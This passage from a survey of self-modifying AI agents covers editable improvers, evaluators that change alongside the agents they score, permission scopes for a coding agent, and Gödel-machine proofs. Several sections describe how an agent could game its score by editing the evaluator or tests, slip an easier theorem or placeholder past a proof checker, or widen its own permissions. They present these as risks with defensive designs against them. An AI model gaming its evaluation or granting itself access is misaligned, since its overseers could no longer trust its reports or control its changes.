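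The editable improver did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks. Its lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant, so its clearest benefit is that nobody had to adapt it. It brought no gain in coding, where it reached 0.267 on the full benchmark, compared with 0.307 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The paper-review scores also overstate the difference in reviewing skill, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and part of the early improvement came from fixing that.

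Zhang and colleagues then tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new field. They took programs that had evolved on the first two tasks, froze their improvers, and gave each 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best agent produced. The gain was 0.0 with the original improver and 0.630 with the transferred programs. Transferring only the improver gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the part that does the tasks, so most of the benefit came from the improver.

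The transferred improvers had written themselves code to track scores across versions and a memory to store conclusions and plans. One improver recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next attempt should combine them. Both tools are useful in almost any field, which may explain why they transferred.

The advantage mostly disappeared with more time. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep editing themselves, programs that started from a transferred version reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The transferred skill saved time, since 50 rounds with a frozen improver had already reached about the same level. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

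An editable improver is also harder to check. A single test run can reveal a broken tool, but the effect of a change to the improver appears only in the agents it later produces, and a harmful change can affect all of those agents and their descendants. The archive offers some protection, because the system can return to a line with a better improver. In the main experiments, the language model, the method of choosing parents and the evaluation stayed fixed. The researchers say this made the experiments more stable and safer but limited how fully the system could modify itself.

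### A fixed core around an editable workspace

If the agent can rewrite most of its own code, its reports of success become unreliable. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker can verify each proof mechanically. The agent can edit a workspace that contains its proof procedure, prompts, tools and improver. A fixed program around the workspace, called the trusted runtime, checks proofs, calculates scores and manages the test problems.

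The trusted runtime checks each proof itself instead of relying on the agent's claim to have solved the problem. It combines the original problem statement with the agent's proof and runs Lean again. It rejects commands that could replace the theorem with an easier one, and placeholders that Lean would otherwise accept for an unfinished proof. The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime reverts or rejects any changes to protected files. If these protections hold, the agent can change how it looks for a proof but not how proofs are checked.

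In a single run of 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the best agent solved rose from 12.7 to 45.1 percent. This shows that an agent with a fixed core can still improve substantially, although a hand-designed system with a different language model has solved 99.2 percent of the same problems. Progress was uneven, and a version from the ninth generation solved only 11.9 percent, slightly fewer than the starting agent.

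The boundary also blocked some designs. One agent tried to add an index of known lemmas to help it break proofs into parts, but its code needed to start other programs, which the runtime forbids. Its successor removed that code and solved only 13 percent of the practice problems. Other agents were free to make large changes but didn't. Several planned to split proofs into separately verified steps, then abandoned the plan as too large or risky and returned to patching whole proofs using Lean's error messages. One wrote the fix that such steps required but left it out. The score counted only finished proofs, so a small repair might raise it immediately, while a half-built method would add nothing.

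### When the evaluator changes

Designers sometimes have a good reason to change the evaluator. An agent may have mastered the test tasks, or its work, such as writing research papers, may have no test. But if the agent and the evaluator change together, a higher score may reflect a better agent or an easier evaluation.

The risk is greatest if the agent can edit the evaluator, since it can then game the score directly. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses two agents to design optimization algorithms. One may edit both agents, while the other may edit only the algorithm's project files, which include the training problems and the testing procedure. An edit to the testing procedure could thus raise the score without improving the algorithm.

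Li and colleagues changed the problems but kept the checker. When the best agent solved more than 30 percent of the practice problems, the system replaced up to six that every agent in that generation had solved, often with harder ones. It then ran the best agent on the new set and adjusted a difficulty coefficient $c$ so that this agent's adjusted score stayed the same:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{r_{t+1}}$$

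Here $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$ are the shares of problems that the agent solved before and after the change. (The full formula also sets a minimum for $r_{t+1}$.) If the agent's share falls from 40 to 32 percent, $c$ rises from 1 to 1.25, and the system multiplies every later score by 1.25. By the end of the run, $c$ was 3.17. Each adjustment depends on a single agent, and the errors accumulate. Part of the best agent's high score is probably luck, so some of its drop on the second test may not be due to harder problems.

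A control run with fixed practice problems reached 32.0 percent on the held-out test. This doesn't show that changing the problems caused the first run's better result, because each version of the system ran only once, and the researchers tested nine agents from the first run but only two from the control. A second-generation agent in the first run also solved 38.9 percent before its practice problems had changed much.

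Changing the checker is more difficult. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with results from RQGM, a system built to improve agents and their evaluators together. In one test, two AI writers each produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided which to accept.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted from a writer developed with a fixed evaluator | Papers accepted from the best RQGM writer |
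|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from a fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| RQGM reviewer | 10% | 31% |

Reviewers accept anywhere from 1 to 64 percent of the same set of papers by the first writer. If a system replaced the writer and the reviewer together, a more lenient reviewer could easily look like a better writer. Each row uses the same reviewer for both writers, so the difference between the two columns reflects the writers.

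RQGM applies this principle by dividing the search into periods. During each period, one frozen evaluator scores every agent while the search develops candidate evaluators and tests them against an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as real papers and the conference's decisions on them. At the end of the period, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better.

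The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. For an evaluator with $S$ right answers and $F$ wrong ones, the estimate is

$$BB_\epsilon = \text{Quantile}_\epsilon\left[\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)\right]$$

with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the results, and the formula takes the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95 percent probability. Nine right answers out of ten give about 0.64, while 80 out of 100 give about 0.73. The evaluator with more evidence wins despite its lower raw score, which makes a lucky short run less likely to decide the choice.

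When a new evaluator replaces an old one, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and their work, and the new evaluator rescores that work when the search returns to it. In a test without this deletion, old scores accumulated until evaluators stopped changing and the search kept revisiting the same agents.

Keeping one evaluator for the whole search is also risky. In another test by Iacob and colleagues, a writer working against a permanently fixed reviewer eventually had all 75 of its test papers accepted, far above the rate at which people accept papers, so the reviewer's scores no longer helped the search choose between writers. That reviewer judged about 78 percent of the anchor papers correctly, while reviewers in the full system reached 95 percent, though with a wide margin of error.

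The anchor protects the evaluator only on the kind of material it contains. Reviewers that did well on human-written papers were too lenient with AI-written ones, so the researchers added a second test that rewards a new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it was 80 percent accurate on held-out human-written papers, compared with 84 percent for the reviewer it replaced. Changing the evaluator can therefore involve deciding which errors matter more.

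The best RQGM writer still did better when its own system's reviewer was left out, with an average acceptance rate of 44 percent against 26. But all the reviewers were language models, so this isn't evidence that people would prefer the papers. In coding, where ordinary tests were available, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the pass rate on held-out tasks from 75.0 to 82.1 percent. That is a difference of two tasks out of 28, with only one search for each method.

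### A scope for a simple coding agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. The language model is fixed, and the agent may propose changes to its own harness overnight. A cautious first scope could look like this:

| Part | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | Editable, up to a maximum length | People can read and remove them, and the model follows each note less reliably as they pile up |
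| Tools | Editable | The log shows which tasks used a faulty tool |
| Code that prepares the model's input and decides when work stops | Editable, one region at a time | Some faults exist only here, and small changes are easier to trace |
| The agent's time and step limits | Editable below a fixed ceiling | Some tasks need more time, but a faulty loop must not run without end |
| Improver | Read-only at first | Judging a new improver takes many rounds, and an editable one brought no clear gain in coding |
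| Results on practice tasks | Readable only | The improver needs evidence about failures but must not alter it |
| Tasks used for selection and final testing | Hidden | The improver could otherwise write changes that fit only those tasks |
| Evaluator and acceptance rule | Read-only | Scores remain comparable, and people can replace the evaluator between periods and score the old versions again |
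| Installer, backups and rollback | Read-only, in a separate process | A faulty change must not disable its own removal |
| Record of changes | Written by a separate process | People need a reliable history to find the cause of a fault |
| The scope itself | Read-only | An agent that can edit its permissions can give itself access to everything else |

The agent can still ask for a change to a read-only part by writing a request for a person to review. For example, if a useful tool needs to start another program, the company can approve that program without removing the general ban.

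## Proposing a change from evidence about failures

The scope limits where the improver may edit, but in a harness of thousands of lines, nearly all the permitted edits are useless. A language model can rule out many of them because it has learned from training what working code looks like. To rule out most of the rest, it needs evidence of how this particular agent fails, which has to come from records of the agent's runs.

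### From a failure to an edit

A directed proposal takes five steps:

1. Collect failures. The improver gathers records of runs that went badly, including the prompts, tool calls, outputs and error messages, and preferably some successful runs for comparison.
2. Locate the cause. It follows each run back to the point where it first went wrong and looks for the code or instruction responsible.
3. State what the change should do. A sentence about the intended behaviour gives a reviewer something to check the edit against.
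4. Write the smallest edit that does it. A small edit puts less working code at risk, and if the score changes there are fewer possible reasons.
5. Predict the effect. The improver names the tasks that should get better and those that should stay the same, so that a wrong diagnosis shows up when the results come in.

This procedure suits software because software failures leave unusually concrete evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that compiler messages and stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress when a program crashed) help locate a fault, and that the improver can often reproduce the fault from stored versions of the code. But many harness faults produce no error message.

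*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the log of its own system, in which a coding agent, the improver, rewrites harnesses. The improver started from Terminus-KIRA, an existing harness for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In the run records, it found agents that had solved a task early and then spent dozens of steps rechecking it. It traced this to a flag in the harness. When an agent declares a task complete, the harness sets the flag and shows a checklist, and the agent must declare completion a second time to finish. Any command the agent runs to check its work clears the flag, so the next declaration brings up the checklist again. The improver deleted the two lines that clear the flag so that agents could check their work without restarting the procedure, and it predicted that the loops would stop.

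The new version scored lower than the original. Perhaps the repeated checks, though wasteful, also caught mistakes. The improver had described one fault precisely, but that wasn't enough to predict how the whole harness would perform without it.

### An early comparison with random mutation

Until a few years ago, nearly all genetic programming changed code at random. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random changes with edits by a language model. The model had 300 million parameters, which was small even then. It was trained on code changes from GitHub to predict each change from the original file and the programmer's short message about its purpose.

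The researchers took a short, correct function that checks whether four bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and added up to five bugs. Each of the first four bugs gave one variable a wrong name, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. Each method had one step to make the broken function pass its tests.

The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose. With all five bugs, it never succeeded in 100,000 trials, which puts its true success rate below about 3 in 100,000. The language model did about as well with four bugs as with one. Its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, and even then it repaired some of the functions. A model that recognizes one wrong name can correct the other three for the same reason, while random mutation has to find every part of a coordinated edit by chance. In another function, with two wrong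 signs, the second bug made random mutation much less successful but had no effect on the model's success rate.

The comparison favoured the model in some respects. The model received a function with a comment explaining its purpose and a first line listing the correct variable names, along with the message "Fixed bugs." Random mutation can't use any of this. Lehman and colleagues also used a simple form of random mutation, though they limited it to replacing single elements of the program, which gave it the best chance against these bugs. The model saw no failed tests or run records, so the experiment measures the value of general knowledge about code rather than the value of diagnosis.

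Other researchers then replaced random mutation with language models in many kinds of program search, with mixed results at first. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that up to 75 percent more of the model's edits passed the unit tests than random insertions did. But in a local search, which builds on one version at a time, random edits to whole statements produced the best improvement and the model's edits came second. An edit can pass every test because it changes very little. Since then, improvers have become agents that open files, run commands and read the results. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

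### Scores, summaries and full records

Lee and colleagues also tested how much an improver needs to know about earlier attempts. A fixed language model received labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new cases, for instance by naming the criminal charge that fit a description of events or the disease that fit a list of symptoms. The improver rewrote the code that decided which examples to store and which to show the model. The researchers always let the improver read the code and scores of earlier candidates, and varied what else it could read.

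| Evidence for the improver | Median accuracy of its candidates | Accuracy of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full records of the runs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median candidate from the search with full records was better than the best candidate from either of the other searches. The summaries added almost nothing, probably because whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows the cause of the failure. The writer might report that the model confused two similar charges, for example, but leave out that the harness had discarded the one stored case the model needed to tell them apart.

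These accuracies come from the tasks that guided the search. On held-out tasks, the harness that the researchers selected from the full-record search reached 48.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.9 percent for the best one designed by people. In the researchers' largest setting, testing one candidate could produce 10 million tokens of records, while earlier methods gave the improver at most about 30,000 tokens per step. An improver with full records may therefore do better partly because it spends more computation on reading, although it doesn't read everything. In the TerminalBench-2 search, it opened a median of 82 files per round, with about as many run records as code files.

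In the log of that search, the improver's first two candidates made different repairs to the code, but both also included a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. The score fell from 64.4 percent to 58.9 and 57.8. The improver attributed both drops to the shared prompt, concluding that agents were deleting things they still needed. It then tested the code repairs with the old prompt, and the score recovered to 63.3 percent. This supports the diagnosis, although the repairs still brought no gain over the original score.

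Three more candidates scored below the original, including the one with the two deleted lines. In the seventh round, the improver left the existing procedures alone and added a command that lists the installed programming languages, package managers and files before the agent's first step. It predicted that this would save three to five turns of exploration on tasks that depend on a lot of other software. That candidate was the best so far. The harness the search produced solved 76.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 74.7 percent for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. The difference is less than two tasks out of 89, and the same 89 tasks had guided the search.

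### Comparing tasks and agents

The improver found the harmful prompt by comparing two failures. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons a regular part of the search. Its system, MGM, builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which edits a coding agent after reading the record of one failed run. MGM can also give the improver two records from the same agent on different tasks and ask for a shared weakness, or give it the records of two agents on the same task. If one of those agents solved the task, the improver works out what it did differently and writes its own version of that behaviour into the other agent, without copying code. The comparisons need no additional runs because they use records from earlier tests.

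Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent consists of many parts, each of which is either correct or faulty, and it solves a task only if every part that the task uses is correct. Let $M$ be the set of faulty parts and $C$ the set of parts that the improver suspects after reading the evidence. If it picks a suspect at random, and repairs a faulty part with probability $s$ once it has picked one, the chance that the edit fixes something is

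$$p = s \cdot \frac{|C \cap M|}{|C|}$$

Suppose a failed task uses ten parts, one of which is faulty, and $s = 0.6$. The chance of a fix is then $0.6 \times 1/10 = 0.06$. If another task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only three parts, the improver needs to consider only those three, and the chance rises to $0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.2$.

The calculation assumes that the two failures have the same cause. If they don't, the three parts may include neither faulty part, in which case the chance drops to zero. The researchers' proof that comparisons help assumes this kind of error doesn't occur. Their computer simulation takes the size of the advantage as an input, so it can't show that the advantage exists. The evidence that it does comes from experiments with real agents, in which HGM and MGM started from the same agent and each had 200 test runs and 24 edits.

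| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 repairs to real software | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 exercises in several programming languages | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after the Polyglot search | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after the Polyglot search | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of three tasks. The Polyglot search provides stronger evidence, because the lead is larger and the improved agent also did better on two sets of tasks that were not used in the search.

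It is less clear which comparison helps. MGM reached 79.7 percent on Polyglot without comparisons between tasks, and 74.6 percent without comparisons between agents. The second score is lower than the 77.9 percent reached by HGM, which makes neither comparison. Either comparing tasks doesn't help on its own, or results vary by several points from one search to the next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeated searches. MGM also tests its agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed, which may account for part of the gain.

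### MOSS, step by step

The experiments so far used benchmarks, which supply failures on demand. MOSS, the system that rewrites the code of agents in daily use, has to find failures in conversations. A scheduled program goes through new conversations in segments and scores each one on the points a good answer should cover. Segments with weak or missing points go into a batch, and users can have the agent check a conversation they are unhappy with. By default, a batch closes after eight segments. A larger batch would give more reliable evidence about the fault, but users would have to put up with it for longer.

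Cai and colleagues divide the work on a batch into seven stages:

1. Locate reads the failed runs and writes a diagnosis. It may not suggest a fix.
2. Plan names the root cause, the files to change, the logic to add and the code to leave alone.
3. Plan-Review approves the plan or rejects it, either because it targets the wrong part of the system or because it is too narrow.
4. Implement writes the code.
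5. Code-Review compares the code with the plan. If it rejects the code, MOSS discards it and Implement starts again.
6. Task-Evaluate scores the candidate after MOSS has run it on the tasks in the batch. It uses the same four to seven points per task in every round.
7. Verdict declares the batch fixed, asks for another round, or gives up because the language model or the design of the harness is the obstacle.

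A coding agent carries out each stage in a separate call, while an ordinary program controls the order. Cai and colleagues argue that a single prompt for all seven stages would overload the model and give worse results. Writing the diagnosis separately probably also makes it harder for the improver to pick a fix first and justify it afterwards.

In the case study, the batch consisted of two office tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version. One was to identify the support tickets that had broken the rules on response times. The other was to find the failing restocking jobs, the broken connection between systems, and the goods that were running short. The agent, OpenClaw with the language model DeepSeek V3.2, gave incomplete answers. It left out tickets, described others as impossible to judge, and sometimes assigned a ticket to the wrong customer.

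Locate found the cause in how the harness handles tool-call results. One component adds explanatory notes, but only to results from the special-purpose tools its designers had in mind. The agent usually fetched the data with general-purpose commands, so it got no notes. It also packed several lookups into one command, and the harness returned the results merged, so it was no longer clear which result belonged to which request.

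The patch added a note to results from general-purpose commands that cover several items, and it blocked commands that bundle lookups, so that the agent would make the lookups one at a time. It added 177 lines in three files, one of which contains tests, and removed one line. It passed both reviews, and MOSS marked the batch as fixed after one round. The table shows scores from a separate grading program on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three runs. The pass mark is 0.75.

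| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket audit, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ticket audit, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking check, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking check, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The change was tested on the same four tasks that prompted it. The scores therefore show that MOSS can reduce failures it has already seen, but not whether the agent got better at anything else or whether the ban on bundled lookups slows down work in which bundling did no harm. After the patch, the restocking check scored twice as high in English as in Chinese, either because the fix works better in English or because three runs are too few to average out luck. Only the English restocking check reached the pass mark on average.

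According to Liu and colleagues, earlier self-modifying agents usually edit themselves after reading the record of a recent failure. This makes the contrast that Cai and colleagues draw between MOSS and earlier agents that mutate at random misleading, and not only for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Cai and colleagues themselves credit Meta-Harness with using run records. HGM and MGM use a weighted lottery to choose which agent to work on next, but the edit itself still responds to evidence. MOSS differs more clearly in purpose, because it looks for a change that repairs particular failures in one user's conversations, while the earlier systems accept any change that raises a general score.

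### Learning from failed predictions

Failures can also direct changes in a system without a language model. Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues built one such system, AERA, described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). It starts with a short list of the kinds of things in its world, a few high-level goals and a few causal models, which are small rules that predict what will follow from what. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposal for a related system, describes AERA's models as modular and able to adjust themselves to predict better.

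AERA learns only when a prediction turns out wrong or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It then makes a small addition to its set of models. Suppose a model predicts that a pushed cup will slide, but a tall cup tips over instead. The system could add a model for tall cups and keep the old one for other cups.

The cause of a failure is much easier to locate in AERA than in an agent with a language model, because each failed prediction can be traced to the model that made it. When such an agent gives a bad answer, the fault could be almost anywhere in the harness or in the language model itself. AERA also keeps checking the models it adds, since they continue to make predictions that can fail.

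AERA learned complex tasks, but only by observation, and its designers had not yet shown that the approach works on a larger scale. It also doesn't learn from a fault that never causes a surprise. If a slow method works exactly as predicted, for example, nothing prompts the system to look for a faster one. The designers extended AERA's architecture only by adding to it, without altering existing parts. The improver in Lee and colleagues' search adopted the same policy for its seventh candidate, after six failures.

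### Wrong diagnoses and familiar fixes

Better evidence doesn't guarantee a better edit. Liu and colleagues note that a language model must still infer the cause of a failure from the records, and that a model that is very good at coding may be worse at this than one with stronger general reasoning. A wrong diagnosis can also do more damage than a random edit, because a competent patch for the wrong fault may run without errors and stay in the agent, whereas most random edits fail the tests. Later proposals may then build on the wrong diagnosis.

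Language models also tend to keep proposing the same kinds of changes, as with the 72 percent of HGM's variants that only wrapped another layer of code around a tool. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this tendency in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had a language model make 300 successive edits to a program written in a small artificial language for steering an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid edit and gave no scores, so that only the model's habits determined how the program changed. In their main experiment, they ran 150 such chains with 50 different wordings of the instruction.

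They counted the different programs and skeletons in each chain. A skeleton is a program's structure of conditions and loops with the details left blank. An edit that turns "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" into "if there is a wall ahead, turn right" makes a new program with the same skeleton. In 87 percent of these 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 edits. Random mutation produced about 143. Many of the model's chains repeated short cycles of programs, and one spent most of its length alternating between two programs.

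The number of skeletons the model produced depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In a second experiment, the researchers ran 30 more chains for each of four wordings. The model produced 140 skeletons on average when asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as random mutation, but only 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". This creates a tradeoff for directed change, because small edits are easier to check and trace, but asking for them can keep the improver from ever trying a different design. In a third experiment with seven models, the number also varied by model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons and Claude Sonnet 4 as few as one, though the researchers ran each model only once per instruction.

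An improver that reads about failures should repeat itself less than the model in the experiment, which had no goal and no record of what it had already tried, and worked in a language it would hardly have seen in training. New failures give an improver new things to fix, and a list of rejected proposals helps it avoid repeating them. But the improver in the TerminalBench-2 search could read its whole history and still spent most of its first six rounds on the prompt and the procedure for completing a task.

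These habits are a reason to keep some undirected variety in the search. Random edits don't share a language model's bias toward the familiar, and in the 2023 experiment they produced the best improvement even though fewer of them passed the tests. Lehman and colleagues add that a language model is of little help when the program needed is unlike anything in its training data, while random mutation can in principle work on any kind of program.

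A search can also keep a variety of programs instead of only the best one. Lehman and colleagues combined their model with MAP-Elites, a method that stores the best program of each type. They applied it to simulated walking robots, which were absent from the model's training data, and sorted the designs by height, width and mass. Starting from simple designs written by hand, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working robots. The researchers deliberately gave the model vague instructions, and three times in ten they told it only to make a small change to the function.

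A designer could reserve one candidate in ten for random or loosely instructed edits and test them like the rest. If a test takes seconds, this adds little time. In a system like MOSS, which must build each candidate and run it several times on every failed task, even a few such edits would use a noticeable part of the budget.

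## Proving that a change helps before making it

An improver can diagnose a fault correctly and still write a change that makes the agent worse. Tests catch many such changes, but only in the situations they include. If each change has one chance in a thousand of doing harm that no test detects, independently of the others, the probability that none of 1,000 changes does such harm is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. If those assumptions are true, an agent that makes only changes that are proved to help can make any number of them without this risk.

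The best-known design for such an agent is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. The design is theoretical, and nobody appears to have built a complete version.

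### The solver, the proof searcher and the axioms

The machine's initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the software, including rewrites of itself. The machine's goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect in the rest of its life:

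$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine, including its program, and $Env$ is the state of its environment. The sum adds the rewards $r(\tau)$ from the present step $t$ to the last step $T$. The distribution $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the environment's responses. $\mu$ may be unknown, except that it belongs to a known set of distributions.

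The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Schmidhuber lists six groups:

- hardware: how each instruction changes the machine's state
- rewards and costs: for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives
- environment: how the inputs may depend on what the machine does
- mathematics: arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of bits
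- initial state: the machine's own starting program
- utility: the formula for the goal

The axioms about the initial state look circular, because they belong to the program they describe. Schmidhuber replies that this is no fundamental problem, since a program can contain a routine that prints the program's own code. The machine can also read part of its memory and add the contents to a proof as a theorem with a time stamp. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

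The searcher looks for proofs by running programs that write them. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques, and the searcher gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. He proves that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best technique would take alone, but the factor can be huge. Suppose the right technique consists of 20 instructions, each from a set of 10, so its initial probability is $10^{-20}$, and it needs 1,000 steps. The search may then take about $10^{23}$ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher too, so an early discovery could make the rest of the search much faster.

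### The target theorem

A candidate rewrite comes as a program, *switchprog*, that would carry it out. Before running that program, the machine must prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit that determines whether *switchprog* takes over at time $t_1$, and $\oplus$ means "with this bit set to". The left side is therefore the expected utility of switching, and the right side is the expected utility of keeping the present code and continuing to search. $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine can't finish the check by $t_1$, it does not switch.

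Schmidhuber calls a proved switch globally optimal because the right side of the target theorem, the value of continuing to search, includes every better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 units per step but delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching, it would find a rewrite after 100 steps that earns 5 units per step. Switching now yields $1{,}000 \times 2 = 2{,}000$ units, while continuing yields $100 \times 1 + 900 \times 5 = 4{,}600$, so the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. If the first rewrite kept the searcher and didn't delay the second, switching now would yield $100 \times 2 + 900 \times 5 = 4{,}700$ units, and the theorem would be true.

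The utility covers the machine's whole remaining life, so it includes the effects of later rewrites that a switch makes possible. By the same rule, the machine may replace its utility function only if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

The new program is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular searcher would otherwise achieve, and a far better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The result also depends on the utility function, which may reward the wrong thing, and on the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them describes a sensor that has since broken, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

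Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with a certain probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a more general difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its model has to fit inside that world, so it can't model everything in full detail, as traditional theories of rational action assume it can.

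The machine must also forgo any improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the claim that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. More often, presumably, a proof exists but is too long to find in time. Schmidhuber correctly replies that people cannot prove such improvements either. But people often adopt useful changes without a proof.

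### A faster routine and a new tool

Some changes are easy to prove useful. Suppose the solver often adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, and the candidate uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead. The proof has four parts:

1. Outputs. Both versions give 1 for $n = 1$. If they agree for some $n$, then adding $n+1$ to $n(n+1)/2$ gives $(n+1)(n+2)/2$, so they also agree for the next number.
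2. Hardware. A 64-bit computer can hold the sum for $n$ up to about 6.1 billion, but the product $n(n+1)$ becomes too large at about 4.3 billion. The formula therefore fails in this range, unless it halves whichever of $n$ and $n+1$ is even before multiplying. Tests with ordinary numbers would miss this, but a proof from the hardware axioms can't go through until the improver fixes it.
3. Time. If the loop takes 3,000 steps, the formula takes 10, and the routine will run at least a million more times, the change saves almost 3 billion steps. Installing it might cost 10,000.
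4. Value. The saved steps must increase the expected reward. The change leaves the searcher in place, so the machine doesn't give up any later rewrite.

The machine only has to show which side is larger, which Schmidhuber points out can be much easier than calculating the expected reward on either side. If speed has no effect on the reward, the two sides are equal and the proof fails. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which lets the machine make any change it can prove does no harm.

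Suppose that an agent built around a language model considers adding a tool that searches software documentation. A proof could show that the tool returns every page containing the search term. But whether the tool improves the agent's work depends on facts that axioms don't provide: how often the model calls the tool, how well it uses the results, what users ask for and whether the documentation is up to date. Because the model's weights are known, a proof could in principle establish its output for a single prompt, but the obvious way to construct that proof is to run the model. A proof about all future prompts would also need a description of the users.

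Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability and reasoning about expected values. Calculating those values still requires information about the environment. Axioms that allow every distribution a computer could generate will rarely settle whether one tool is worth adding, while axioms that allow only a few may exclude the real environment. An axiom that the model uses new tools correctly 80 percent of the time might make the proof easy, but someone would have to measure that rate, and the conclusion would be no more reliable than the measurement.

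Schmidhuber also argues against relying on tests. If a machine's reward depends on its whole life, fully testing one way of behaving uses up that life. This is a serious problem for a robot that cannot be repaired, but a much smaller one for a coding agent that people can copy and that does thousands of short tasks.

Yampolskiy describes searching for provably better code as optimal in theory but computationally infeasible. He also reports that Nivel and Thórisson, who built AERA, regard experiment as the only tractable approach to self-programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judge changes by test results, though they keep the name of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. Schmidhuber also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues present in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* as an approximation of the optimal machine.

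### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that works the same way, even with true axioms and unlimited time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. Their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, calls an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat.

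Suppose that an agent uses a theory $T$, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor with the same theory and the same rule. The natural argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
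3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

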